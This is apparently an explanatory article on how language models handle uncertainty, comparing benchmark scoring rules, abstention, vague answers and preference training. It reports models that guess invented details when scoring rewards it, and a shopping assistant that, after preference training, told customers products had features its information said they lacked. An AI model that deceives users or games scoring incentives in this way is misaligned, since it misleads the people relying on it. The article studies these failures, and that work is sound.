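A correct day earns 1 point, a correct year earns 0.54, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1. The table shows average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. "One fixed level" means reducing every more precise answer to the same level of precision, such as the year. The researchers picked that level after seeing which one scored best on the test, so it is a demanding comparison.

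| Model | Ordinary answers | DRAG | One fixed level | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | −35.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | −32.6 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 36.1 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

An overly precise answer can be wrong but still contain correct information. Ministral's dates were right 38% of the time, but 75% of the same answers were right when cut to the year.

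Fine-tuning did at least as well as any other method for the three smaller models, and it requires only one answer per question after training. The results for places were more mixed, and DRAG did better than fine-tuning with both Ministral and Qwen.

For Gemma, the largest model, the fine-tuned answers did worse than the original ones in a comparison of correctness and detail on kinds of question that were not in the training data. In 916 of the 1,103 cases that the original version won, it had declined to answer and the fine-tuned version gave a wrong answer. Ellinger and Groh suggest that their rule may have encouraged these wrong answers, since it teaches a model to answer whenever 80% of its samples agree. They didn't try other thresholds.

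### What broadening cannot repair

If a model is confident about an invented detail, these methods leave it in place. In one example from Goren and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor. With the threshold at 75, the edited version still contained the claim that he died on August 11, 1993, at the age of 94, although he died in January 1983. Methods based on sampling have the same weakness, since an invented detail that appears in every sample looks well supported.

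The choice of confidence measure therefore matters. Goren and colleagues compared several on biographies written by gpt-oss-120b, using AUROC, the chance that a correct claim gets a higher rating than a wrong one. The model's stated confidence scored 0.74, and the best measure based on word probabilities scored 0.69. A third method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" when asked about a claim, scored 0.35, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Broadening still beat deletion when both relied on word probabilities, so its advantage doesn't depend on having the best measure, though its error rate does.

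Developers can also set the threshold using claims whose truth they know, much as Jiang and colleagues do. In Goren and colleagues' tests, the risk was close to the target on average. When they chose thresholds on LongFact and applied them to the biographies, the risk still roughly matched the targets, but the trade-off between risk and coverage was worse.

Another problem is that broadening starts from whatever the model drafted. Suppose a draft about Penwick's fourth chapter includes the invented objection that borrowers would grow careless. The model might broaden this to "borrowers would behave differently" and then to "the proposal would have drawbacks". No amount of broadening would produce the objection about lost income, which the model has grounds for. To give that answer, the model has to abandon the draft and start from what it learned about the book.

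Huang and colleagues' figures suggest that this is common. About 900 claims in the GPT-5.4 drafts were unsupported, and a perfect selector would have replaced only about 250 of them with the broader version, because the other 650 had no supported broader version. Broadening works well when only the finest detail is wrong, as in the Bils birthdays answer, and much less well when the whole claim is invented.

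It also takes time. A biography in Goren and colleagues' study contained about 50 claims, each with four or five possible versions. On ten biographies, the average time per answer rose from 109 to 281 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and from 8.5 to 80 seconds for gpt-oss-20b. Letting the models reason for longer took a similar amount of time, but for gpt-oss-120b it reduced the risk only from 80.9% to 79.3%. Selective Abstraction with a threshold of 80 reduced it to 64.2%, but lost about a quarter of the information. Conformal Linguistic Calibration needs 100 samples per question, which would be hard to justify in an ordinary chat.

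### True answers that fail the request

Raising the threshold makes the answer more accurate but less informative. At a threshold of 98, the Cukor biography has a risk of 17%, down from 70%, but keeps only 18% of the original information. It includes the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult." Goren and colleagues also tried the method on a request for advice about a friend who had stopped replying after an argument. At a threshold of 90, the answer included "Your friend might be experiencing something or be in a particular state."

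To find out whether edited answers are still useful, the researchers compared 100 of them with the originals. The edited answer won 58 times, the original won 21 times, and 21 pairs were ties. This is mostly evidence about what model judges prefer, because three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol judged every pair and one person judged only 30, agreeing with the model's majority verdict on 25. The judges could also look up facts on the web, but a user who can't tell that a detail is wrong might well prefer the more detailed answer.

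The results depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the edited version won 18 of 20 comparisons and lost none. For GPT-5.2, it won 3 and lost 12, even though GPT-5.2's biographies had shown the largest relative improvement over deletion. GPT-5.2 made fewer errors to begin with. In many pairs that the edited version lost, the judges found the two answers about equally correct but the original more specific, clearer or more complete. With only 20 pairs per model, the numbers are rough, but they suggest that a threshold suited to a weak model can make a strong model's answers worse.

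How much detail is enough depends on why the user is asking. "1958" is enough to establish whether Bils was alive for the Moon landing, but not to fill in a form that requires a full date of birth. Confidence scores contain no information about the user's purpose. The students in Ackerman and Goldsmith's study seemed to set a minimum level of usefulness for their answers and risked being wrong to meet it. A model could apply a similar minimum without that risk by declining to answer when its best-supported answer is too broad to help. DRAG has a rough version of this rule: it returns "I don't know" when the samples share nothing meaningful. The fine-tuned rewriter that produced "a positive whole number" evidently had no such rule.

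Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could make a weak system look trustworthy. They recommend reporting the share of claims that are supported, along with how much detail an answer keeps and how much of that detail is supported.

### Saying what is missing

The last step of Selective Abstraction turns the chosen claims into smooth prose, which removes any sign of the editing. A reader told that Cukor "was born in the 1890s" may assume that nobody knows the exact date, when it is easy to look up. The sentence is true but misleading, because people expect a biography to give the date if it is known.

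If the model says "Bils was born in 1958, but I don't know the exact date," the user knows which part of the question is still open and that another source may have the answer. The statement also lowers the risk that the model will guess if the user then asks for the day. If the model has said only "1958," nothing in the conversation makes it less likely to give one of the dates it would have guessed in the first place.

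The note has to name the missing detail. "Some information may be incomplete" could be added to any answer, so the user wouldn't learn what is missing from this one. In a long biography, the system can't add a note for every claim it broadens, but it can add one for each detail the user asked for. If another program will use the answer, the system can label every broadened or omitted claim. Huang and colleagues suggest using these claims to trigger another search or human review.

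Sometimes the withheld guess is worth including. The dates ChatGPT gave for Bils were scattered across the year, so none of them would have helped. If 15 of 20 samples had agreed on December, the model could have written, "He was born in 1958, probably in December." The word "probably" applies only to the month, so the reader can see that the year is not in doubt. Ellinger and Groh propose combining broader answers with hedges in roughly this way.

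A model can be confident about the year and still be wrong, and if it notes that the day is missing, readers might assume that somebody has checked the rest. Goren and colleagues caution against treating a broadened answer as a verified fact. For medical, legal and other high-stakes uses, they also recommend checking sources and having an expert review the answer.

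## How tests score guesses, abstentions and vague answers

Many tests would score the answer "Bils was born in 1958, but I don't know the exact date" as zero, the same as no answer or a wrong full date. A lucky guess would earn full marks. Developers use such scores to compare models and decide which to release, so the scoring can favor a model that guesses over one that admits what it doesn't know.

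### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that guesses at 1,000 birthdays it has never seen will get about three right. It will outscore a model that abstains on all 1,000, even though it gives about 997 wrong dates.

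Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer, because some possible answer always has a chance of being right. Even when a model searches the web and finds nothing, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting that it found nothing.

The incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess on such a test scores better on average than abstaining, even if the model knows nothing, whereas on an open question the model needs some information for guessing to raise its score noticeably. The paper also cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's exam questions and in 57% of its virology questions. A model that rightly declines to answer a faulty question scores zero, just like a model that answers a good question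 incorrectly.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from well-known leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, uses a model judge to rate answers to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with flaws such as hallucinations or missing key information. Kalai and colleagues note that an honest "I don't know" may therefore score lower than an answer with invented facts. The rubric also puts an answer that lacks key information in the same band as one with fabrications.

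One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model can be perfectly calibrated and still get every answer wrong.

### Two models with similar accuracy

In an OpenAI blog post, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The results show how much an accuracy score can leave out.

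| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini two points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

The accuracy gap doesn't necessarily mean that o4-mini knows more. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini for their 2026 article in *Nature*, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction never to abstain. With the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and o4-mini 20.6%. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini scored lower on the plain questions because it abstained on 63.2% of them, not because it knew less.

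GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. When it had to answer nearly everything, its share of right answers rose by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56, so roughly one in ten of the additional answers was right.

### Charging for wrong answers

A test can discourage guessing by taking points off for errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a rule based on a threshold t, the confidence a model should have before it answers:

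- a right answer scores 1
- an abstention scores 0
- a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t)

If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if the expected score is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold t and abstain when it is below.

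The next table applies the rule to the blog post's SimpleQA results. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* article.)

| Threshold t | Points lost per error | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.56 | −2.01 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.12 | −6.51 |

A penalty of just one-twentieth of a point for each error would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point or more, both models would do worse than a program that answers "I don't know" to every question and scores 0. This is a harsh way to judge them, because the questions did not include a warning that errors would lose points.

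A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If t is 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

India's JEE and GATE entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have already used penalties for wrong answers or partial credit for blanks. In tests of language models, the difficulty is choosing the penalty, because a wrong expansion of an acronym usually matters much less than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator.

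### Stating the rule in the question

In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, an approach they call an "open rubric." A student who knows how an exam treats errors can decide when to guess, and a model could do the same. When the rule is hidden, a model that abstains readily does best if the penalty for errors is high, and one that guesses readily does best if it is low. A single model that is told the rule could adapt and do best in both cases.

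They also want developers to change the main benchmarks, such as those for coding and science, instead of adding more hallucination tests. A good result on one hallucination test may count for little if dozens of better-known tests reward guessing.

To see how the rule affects a developer's choices, they tried a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score without the safeguard and the second is the score with it.

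| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told never to abstain | Score, told that an error costs as much as a right answer earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard improved every score when the rule was stated, but it lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would leave it out.

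In the middle column, the models could not abstain, so the researchers replaced the safeguard with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column come from having a second attempt, so they are not evidence about abstention.

Much of the benefit also comes from applying the penalty, not from telling the models about it. When the researchers took a point off for each error without telling the models, the safeguard still improved all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.28. Telling the models about the penalty also made them more careful without the safeguard. Grok 4 then scored 0.22, compared with 0.02 when the penalty was hidden.

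When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt includes a penalty for errors but keep guessing when someone just asks for a date. Tests without a stated scoring rule are closer to ordinary use and could measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be.

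### Whether models follow the threshold

A more basic objection is that a model may respond to the wording of the rule without applying it. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* by putting short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters.

Each prompt stated the rule and a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain," abstention rose to 91%. The increase does not seem to reflect caution, because with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models abstained 5.5 points less at 0.9 than at 0.5.

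Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure shouldn't answer it when it needs to be 90% sure, unless its confidence has changed. Without the extra line, the least consistent version broke this principle on 40% of the questions.

To rule out the possibility that small models can't tell how sure they are, Moon gave them the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

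These results don't apply directly to the largest models, since the four in the *Nature* study did abstain more as the threshold rose. But a larger model can still use the threshold badly. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Developers could have software, rather than the model, decide whether to answer by comparing the model's estimated confidence with the threshold. Raising the threshold would then never increase the number of questions answered. The system would still need good confidence estimates for the questions people ask. When Moon adjusted the estimates using one set of questions and applied them to another, the software did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line.

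An abstention rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is using the rule. Moon recommends also reporting whether the model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it answers.

### Questions that a model should decline

SimpleQA questions all have known answers, so the test can't show whether a model detects when a question has none. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. A request for the fourth chapter of a three-chapter book, for example, would have a false premise.

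In tests of 20 models, increasing model size did little to improve abstention. Training models to reason at length before they answer made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, yet don't abstain when it isn't. If so, more knowledge wouldn't fix the problem, because the models already detect that a question has no answer and don't act on that information. Both studies date from 2025 and may not describe current models.

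### A test that subtracts errors

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark that combines knowledge and abstention in one number. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model gets no search tool and an instruction to answer only if it is confident. Its score is

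100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

A wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a right answer adds, so the threshold for guessing is 50%. Abstentions count as 0, as do "partially correct" answers, which are accurate but not at the requested level of detail. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place (the reference answer is 24.8). "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong.

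When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that always abstained would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that no model came close to abstaining on everything. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

Scores are now much higher. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, with a score of 67. The increase probably understates the progress, because the new version lowered most models' scores by dropping questions that had become too easy.

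Claude Fable 5.2 leads the table because it knows a great deal. It answered 79% of the questions correctly. Its score of 67 means that it got about 12% wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

A separate measure, the "hallucination rate," isolates this tendency by taking wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, comes third at 8%, so a model doesn't need broad knowledge to do well on this measure.

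Artificial Analysis also includes these results in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. Including them is a step toward what Kalai and colleagues asked for. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

This combination can lower a model's score when it replaces an abstention with a right answer. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. If it instead answers one of those 9 correctly, it still has 12 errors, but they are now out of 20 questions it didn't get right rather than 21. Its hallucination rate therefore rises from 57% to 60%, and its combined contribution to the index falls from 10.04 points to 10.00. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones avoids this problem, because that score rises from 67 to 68.

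### Raising precision with trivial claims

Tests of long answers have the opposite weakness, because a model can score well by saying very little. The best-known example, FActScore (Min et al., 2023), splits a biography into atomic claims and reports the share that Wikipedia supports.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that a model can easily inflate this number. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims.

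| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained to repeat easy facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained on trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |

By FActScore alone, GPT-2 appears far more reliable than the ordinary Mistral model, although its biographies say almost nothing.

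CORE is a filter that chooses which claims to check. It works in four steps:

1. A person or a language model lists claims that are true of almost any subject. For biographies, these include "X is a person" and "X is famous."
2. A smaller model estimates the probability P of each claim in the answer, given the trivial claims. The claim's weight is −log P, so a surprising claim weighs more than an obvious one.
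3. Software selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another. It leaves out claims that follow from the trivial list.
4. The usual fact-checker grades the selected claims.

In one of the paper's examples, a sentence describes Michael Collins as the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. Splitting it can also produce the claim "Michael Collins was a pilot." The filter keeps only the most informative version, so the model gets credit only once.

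The filter also stops a model from earning credit by covering every possibility. If an answer includes both "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails", half of its claims are true. But CORE selects the combined claim that the coin landed both heads and tails, which is false and scores 0.

In a further test, the researchers falsified about half of the true claims in some biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, these biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never scored higher than the originals with CORE.

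The list in the first step has to suit the type of request. A tester who lists only very basic claims, such as "the chapter exists," might count "the chapter considers objections" as informative because it doesn't follow from them. For requests about a book's argument, the list should also include what nearly every such chapter does, such as considering objections.

CORE doesn't measure how much an answer leaves out. A biography with a single true, informative claim could score 100%. The creators of LongFact, Wei and colleagues, addressed this in 2024 with a score called F1@K, where K is the number of supported facts a reader would want. It uses precision, the share of claims that are supported, and recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1:

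F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose K is 50. An answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. An answer with 40 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones has a precision and recall of 0.8, so it scores 0.8. The longer answer scores higher despite its errors because it contains four times as many supported claims.

But F1@K counts claims regardless of how informative they are, so fifty true platitudes about the subject could score 1. It also gives the same credit for any relevant fact. If someone asks for the three objections in Penwick's fourth chapter, no number of other facts about the book can replace them.

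### One question under five scoring rules

Suppose a model can give an exact answer that has a 40% chance of being true, a broader one that has a 90% chance, or a generic one that is certain to be true. The table compares the average scores these answers would earn under several scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Exact answer | Broader answer | Generic answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
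| Factual precision | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| AA-Omniscience: 1 if exact, 0 if broader, −1 if false | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 if exact, 0.6 if broader, −1 if false | −0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Information if true, −1 if false | −0.20 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

Exact match rewards a specific guess even when it is more likely to be wrong than right, while precision rewards a generic answer. Under the AA-Omniscience rule, a broader answer can lose a point but never gain one. A model that knows the decade of someone's birth but not the day therefore scores best by abstaining, which is the wrong incentive because the decade would be useful to the reader.

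The fourth rule uses the points from Huang and colleagues' utility score. It scores the broader answer above the guess, with an expected score of 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.44. But it gives the same 0.6 to any correct answer broader than the exact one, so a generic answer that can't be false scores even higher. Huang and colleagues applied the rule to one prepared broader version of each claim, which left little room for such generic answers. They become a problem when a model can choose how broad its answer is.

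The last rule replaces the fixed 0.6 with I(c), Goren and colleagues' measure of how far a claim narrows the possibilities. The table uses the Penwick example's made-up values of 1 for the exact answer, 0.72 for the supported broader one and 0.01 for the generic one. The generic answer is now worth almost nothing. The model should give the exact answer only if that answer has more than about a 77% chance of being right.

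A model could still write a hundred different generic sentences worth 0.01 points each and score as much as it would for the exact answer. Subtracting a small amount for every claim would prevent this, and Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar deduction for CORE. The tester also has to check that each claim is relevant, because Penwick's birthplace narrows the possibilities a good deal but isn't an objection.

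### What model judges accept

Deciding whether an answer is exact, broader or generic takes judgment, and many tests leave it to a language model. This works well for short answers. In Moon's study, a model that sorted replies into right, wrong and abstention agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies. A simple program that looked for known answers and abstention phrases agreed on 83.8%. Two of the study's seven hypotheses came out differently when Moon used the program instead of the model.

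Long answers are harder to grade. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges have marked incorrect long answers as correct, even in mathematics. A judge that can miss errors in a long solution to a problem with a definite answer could also miss them in a fluent chapter summary.

How judges treat vague answers depends on their instructions. Under the lenient instructions in the Conformal Linguistic Calibration study, "Something" was an acceptable answer when the correct one was "Lion." By contrast, Goren and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers told human and model judges to prefer more specific answers. This discourages empty answers, but it can also lead judges to rate an invented date above a correct decade.

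A judge that can't check sources can accept invented ones. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work that makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, the judge sees the finished document but not the files it cites. Artificial Analysis therefore tells the judge not to fail a citation just because it can't check the source, and to assess whether the citation is present, specific and well formed. A made-up reference in the right format could pass this check, though other checks might catch the false claim it supports. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, the company's version of a legal test, compares each document with its sources and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination.

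None of these studies varied only the hedges in an answer or only its vagueness, so they don't show how much either one affects a judge's scores. The closest evidence on hedges is from Tao and colleagues, whose GPT-5 judge typically misjudged how confident an answer sounds by about 17 points out of 100. A tester can measure such biases by having the judge score pairs of answers that state the same facts with and without "likely", and pairs that set a generic answer against a supported one.

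### Grading the six answers

In the Penwick example, a judge with the text of chapter 4 at hand could answer four separate questions about each answer, rather than give one overall impression.

**Which requested details does the answer contain?** Each of the three real objections earns 1 point. A broader but supported version of an objection earns 0.5 points, such as "they would lose income" in place of the objection about rebinding costs.

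**Which details are unsupported?** Each one costs 1 point.

**Is the answer honest about its source?** It earns 0.5 points if it correctly identifies what the model lacks. It loses 0.5 points if it makes a false claim about its source, such as "according to the text you attached" when nothing was attached.

In a swap test, the tester picks five books similar to the one being described and counts how many of them each claim also fits. A claim that fits most of them gets no points.

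A test needs separate point values for hedged details. If a guess marked as a guess earns 0.6 when right and loses 0.3 when wrong, its average score is 0.9p − 0.3, where p is the probability that it is right, compared with 2p − 1 for a flat statement. The best choice is then to abstain when p is below 33%, give a marked guess when it is between 33% and about 64%, and make a flat statement when it is higher. A model therefore scores better by using "likely" only for claims it is moderately sure of than by attaching the word to everything.

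The table shows the results for the six answers, with invented outcomes for the swap test.

| Answer | Requested details | Unsupported details | Statement about source | Similar books it fits | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detail | 3 | 0 | None | 0 of 5 | 3 |
| Invented detail | 0 | 3 | None | 0 of 5 | −3 |
| Invented detail with "likely" | 0 | 3, hedged | None | 0 of 5 | −0.9 |
| Generic answer | 0 | 0 | None | 5 of 5 | 0 |
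| Broader answer the model can support | 1, in broader form | 0 | None | 1 of 5 | 0.5 |
| Abstention that marks the limit | 1, in broader form | 0 | Says what is missing | 1 of 5 | 1 |

The tester chooses the exact point values, and one working for a medical service would probably raise the penalty for unsupported details. The order of the scores matters more than the exact values. The abstention that says what the model doesn't know scores higher than the generic answer, and both score higher than the made-up answer with hedges. Factual precision can't guarantee that the abstention outscores the generic answer.

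A judge who compares the answer with the chapter can't tell a lucky guess from knowledge. Asking the same question several times helps, because the model is unlikely to guess correctly every time.

The half point for honesty could also teach a model to say it doesn't have the text even when it does, so the test should include requests where the tester supplies the chapter. A model that says "I don't have the text" in those cases is wrong. It loses half a point and misses the three points it could have earned by reading the chapter.

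## What training rewards, and what happens when the reward changes

Test scores influence a model indirectly, through developers' decisions about what to build and release. Rewards in post-training change the model directly, because training makes rewarded answers more likely.

### How preference training works

Preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with a model that has already learned from example answers. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices how to score any answer. The model being trained then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's choices.

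Suppose raters compare two answers about the fourth chapter of *The Lending Parish*. One is a list of three invented objections, and the other is an admission that the model can't list the real ones. To a rater who doesn't have the book, the invented list looks like the more complete answer. If raters catch the invention one time in five and otherwise choose the answer that looks complete, the invented objections win 80% of the comparisons, even if no rater prefers false answers. The reward model learns to score them higher, and the chat model learns to write more answers like them.

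### How raters and reward models treat doubt

Early evidence came from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), in which one group of crowdworkers marked specific errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and another group rated the overall quality of each text. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more often about refusals, which are easy to see, than about factual errors, which take work to check.

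The researchers then instructed models to write cautiously or assertively, and checked some of the texts themselves. Crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68, but this doesn't show which influenced the other.

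Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same bias in an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed only by the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86. The bias was much smaller in the human choices used to train this reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways.

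The high score for plain statements matters because readers interpret them as confident. In another part of the study, 25 people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on statements that stressed certainty.

Newer reward models have the same bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAssistant model and four more recent ones, including the leader of a public ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before right and wrong answers. They argue that a good reward model should score a plain right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. All five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

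The researchers reduced this bias without retraining the reward models. They compared a model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then removed the component that distinguished the two versions before the model computed its score. Each reward model then favored plain wording on questions where it ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording where it ranked them incorrectly. All five reward models are open and have at most about eight billion parameters, so those that large companies use internally may behave differently.

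### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, contains almost the same ranking. The February 2025 version puts a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A reward model that scores unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones reverses the last two.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be calibrated and open about its confidence. It also says Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague, but that explicitly declining to answer doesn't have to be vague. It lists needless caveats among the failures of an overcautious model.

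Test results are only indirect evidence of whether models follow these rules. In Artificial Analysis' October 2026 test, Claude Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it did not get right, which seems to conflict with the goal of calibration. But it gave more than six right answers for every wrong one, so confidence may have been justified for most of its answers. The scores don't show how confidently the model stated its wrong answers.

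*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested whether 11 leading models would abstain when wrong answers lost points. It told the models the size of the penalty and asked them to maximize their expected score on math, medical and science questions. They almost never abstained, even when the penalty rose from 1 point to 100. If a right answer earns one point, a model facing the 100-point penalty should answer only when it has a more than 99% chance of being right.

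The four models in the *Nature* study by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the stated penalty rose. This may be because the study used obscure factual questions, and a model may detect a missing fact more easily than a mistake in its own reasoning. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Preference training and indifference to truth

Preference training can also weaken the connection between what a model internally treats as true and what it tells the user. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured this with an index based on an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index is

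BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between two things: the probability the model gives a statement when asked about it directly, and whether it tells the user that the statement is true.

Suppose a model gives two televisions a 90% chance of having a certain feature and two others a 10% chance. If it tells customers that only the first two have the feature, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it says that only one television from each pair has the feature, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes has an r of −1. Its index is also 0, because the index measures indifference to truth and the model's claims still depend on what it believes.

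In the main experiment, Llama models acted as assistants in a simulated shop. The assistant had information about the products' features, while the customer saw only the prices. Preference training rewarded the models for the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told customers that the cheapest product had the feature they wanted.

| What the assistant's information said | Before training | After training |
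|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the second row, a user asks for a detail the model doesn't have. Before training, the model usually treated the detail as unknown, and afterward it usually asserted it. The index rose by about 0.29. The researchers attribute the rise to a change in what the model reported, because its internal estimates had not become similarly confused.

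In one example, a customer asked which of three televisions had HDR, a display feature, but the product information didn't specify it for any of them. Before training, the model said it didn't have this information, but still suggested one of the televisions. After training, it said two were "likely to have HDR capability", which sounded like an estimate even though the information was missing.

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. They repeated the count on two other sets of prompts, one covering 100 kinds of assistant, such as financial advisers, and the other covering political topics. The last column shows how well human raters agreed with each other, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

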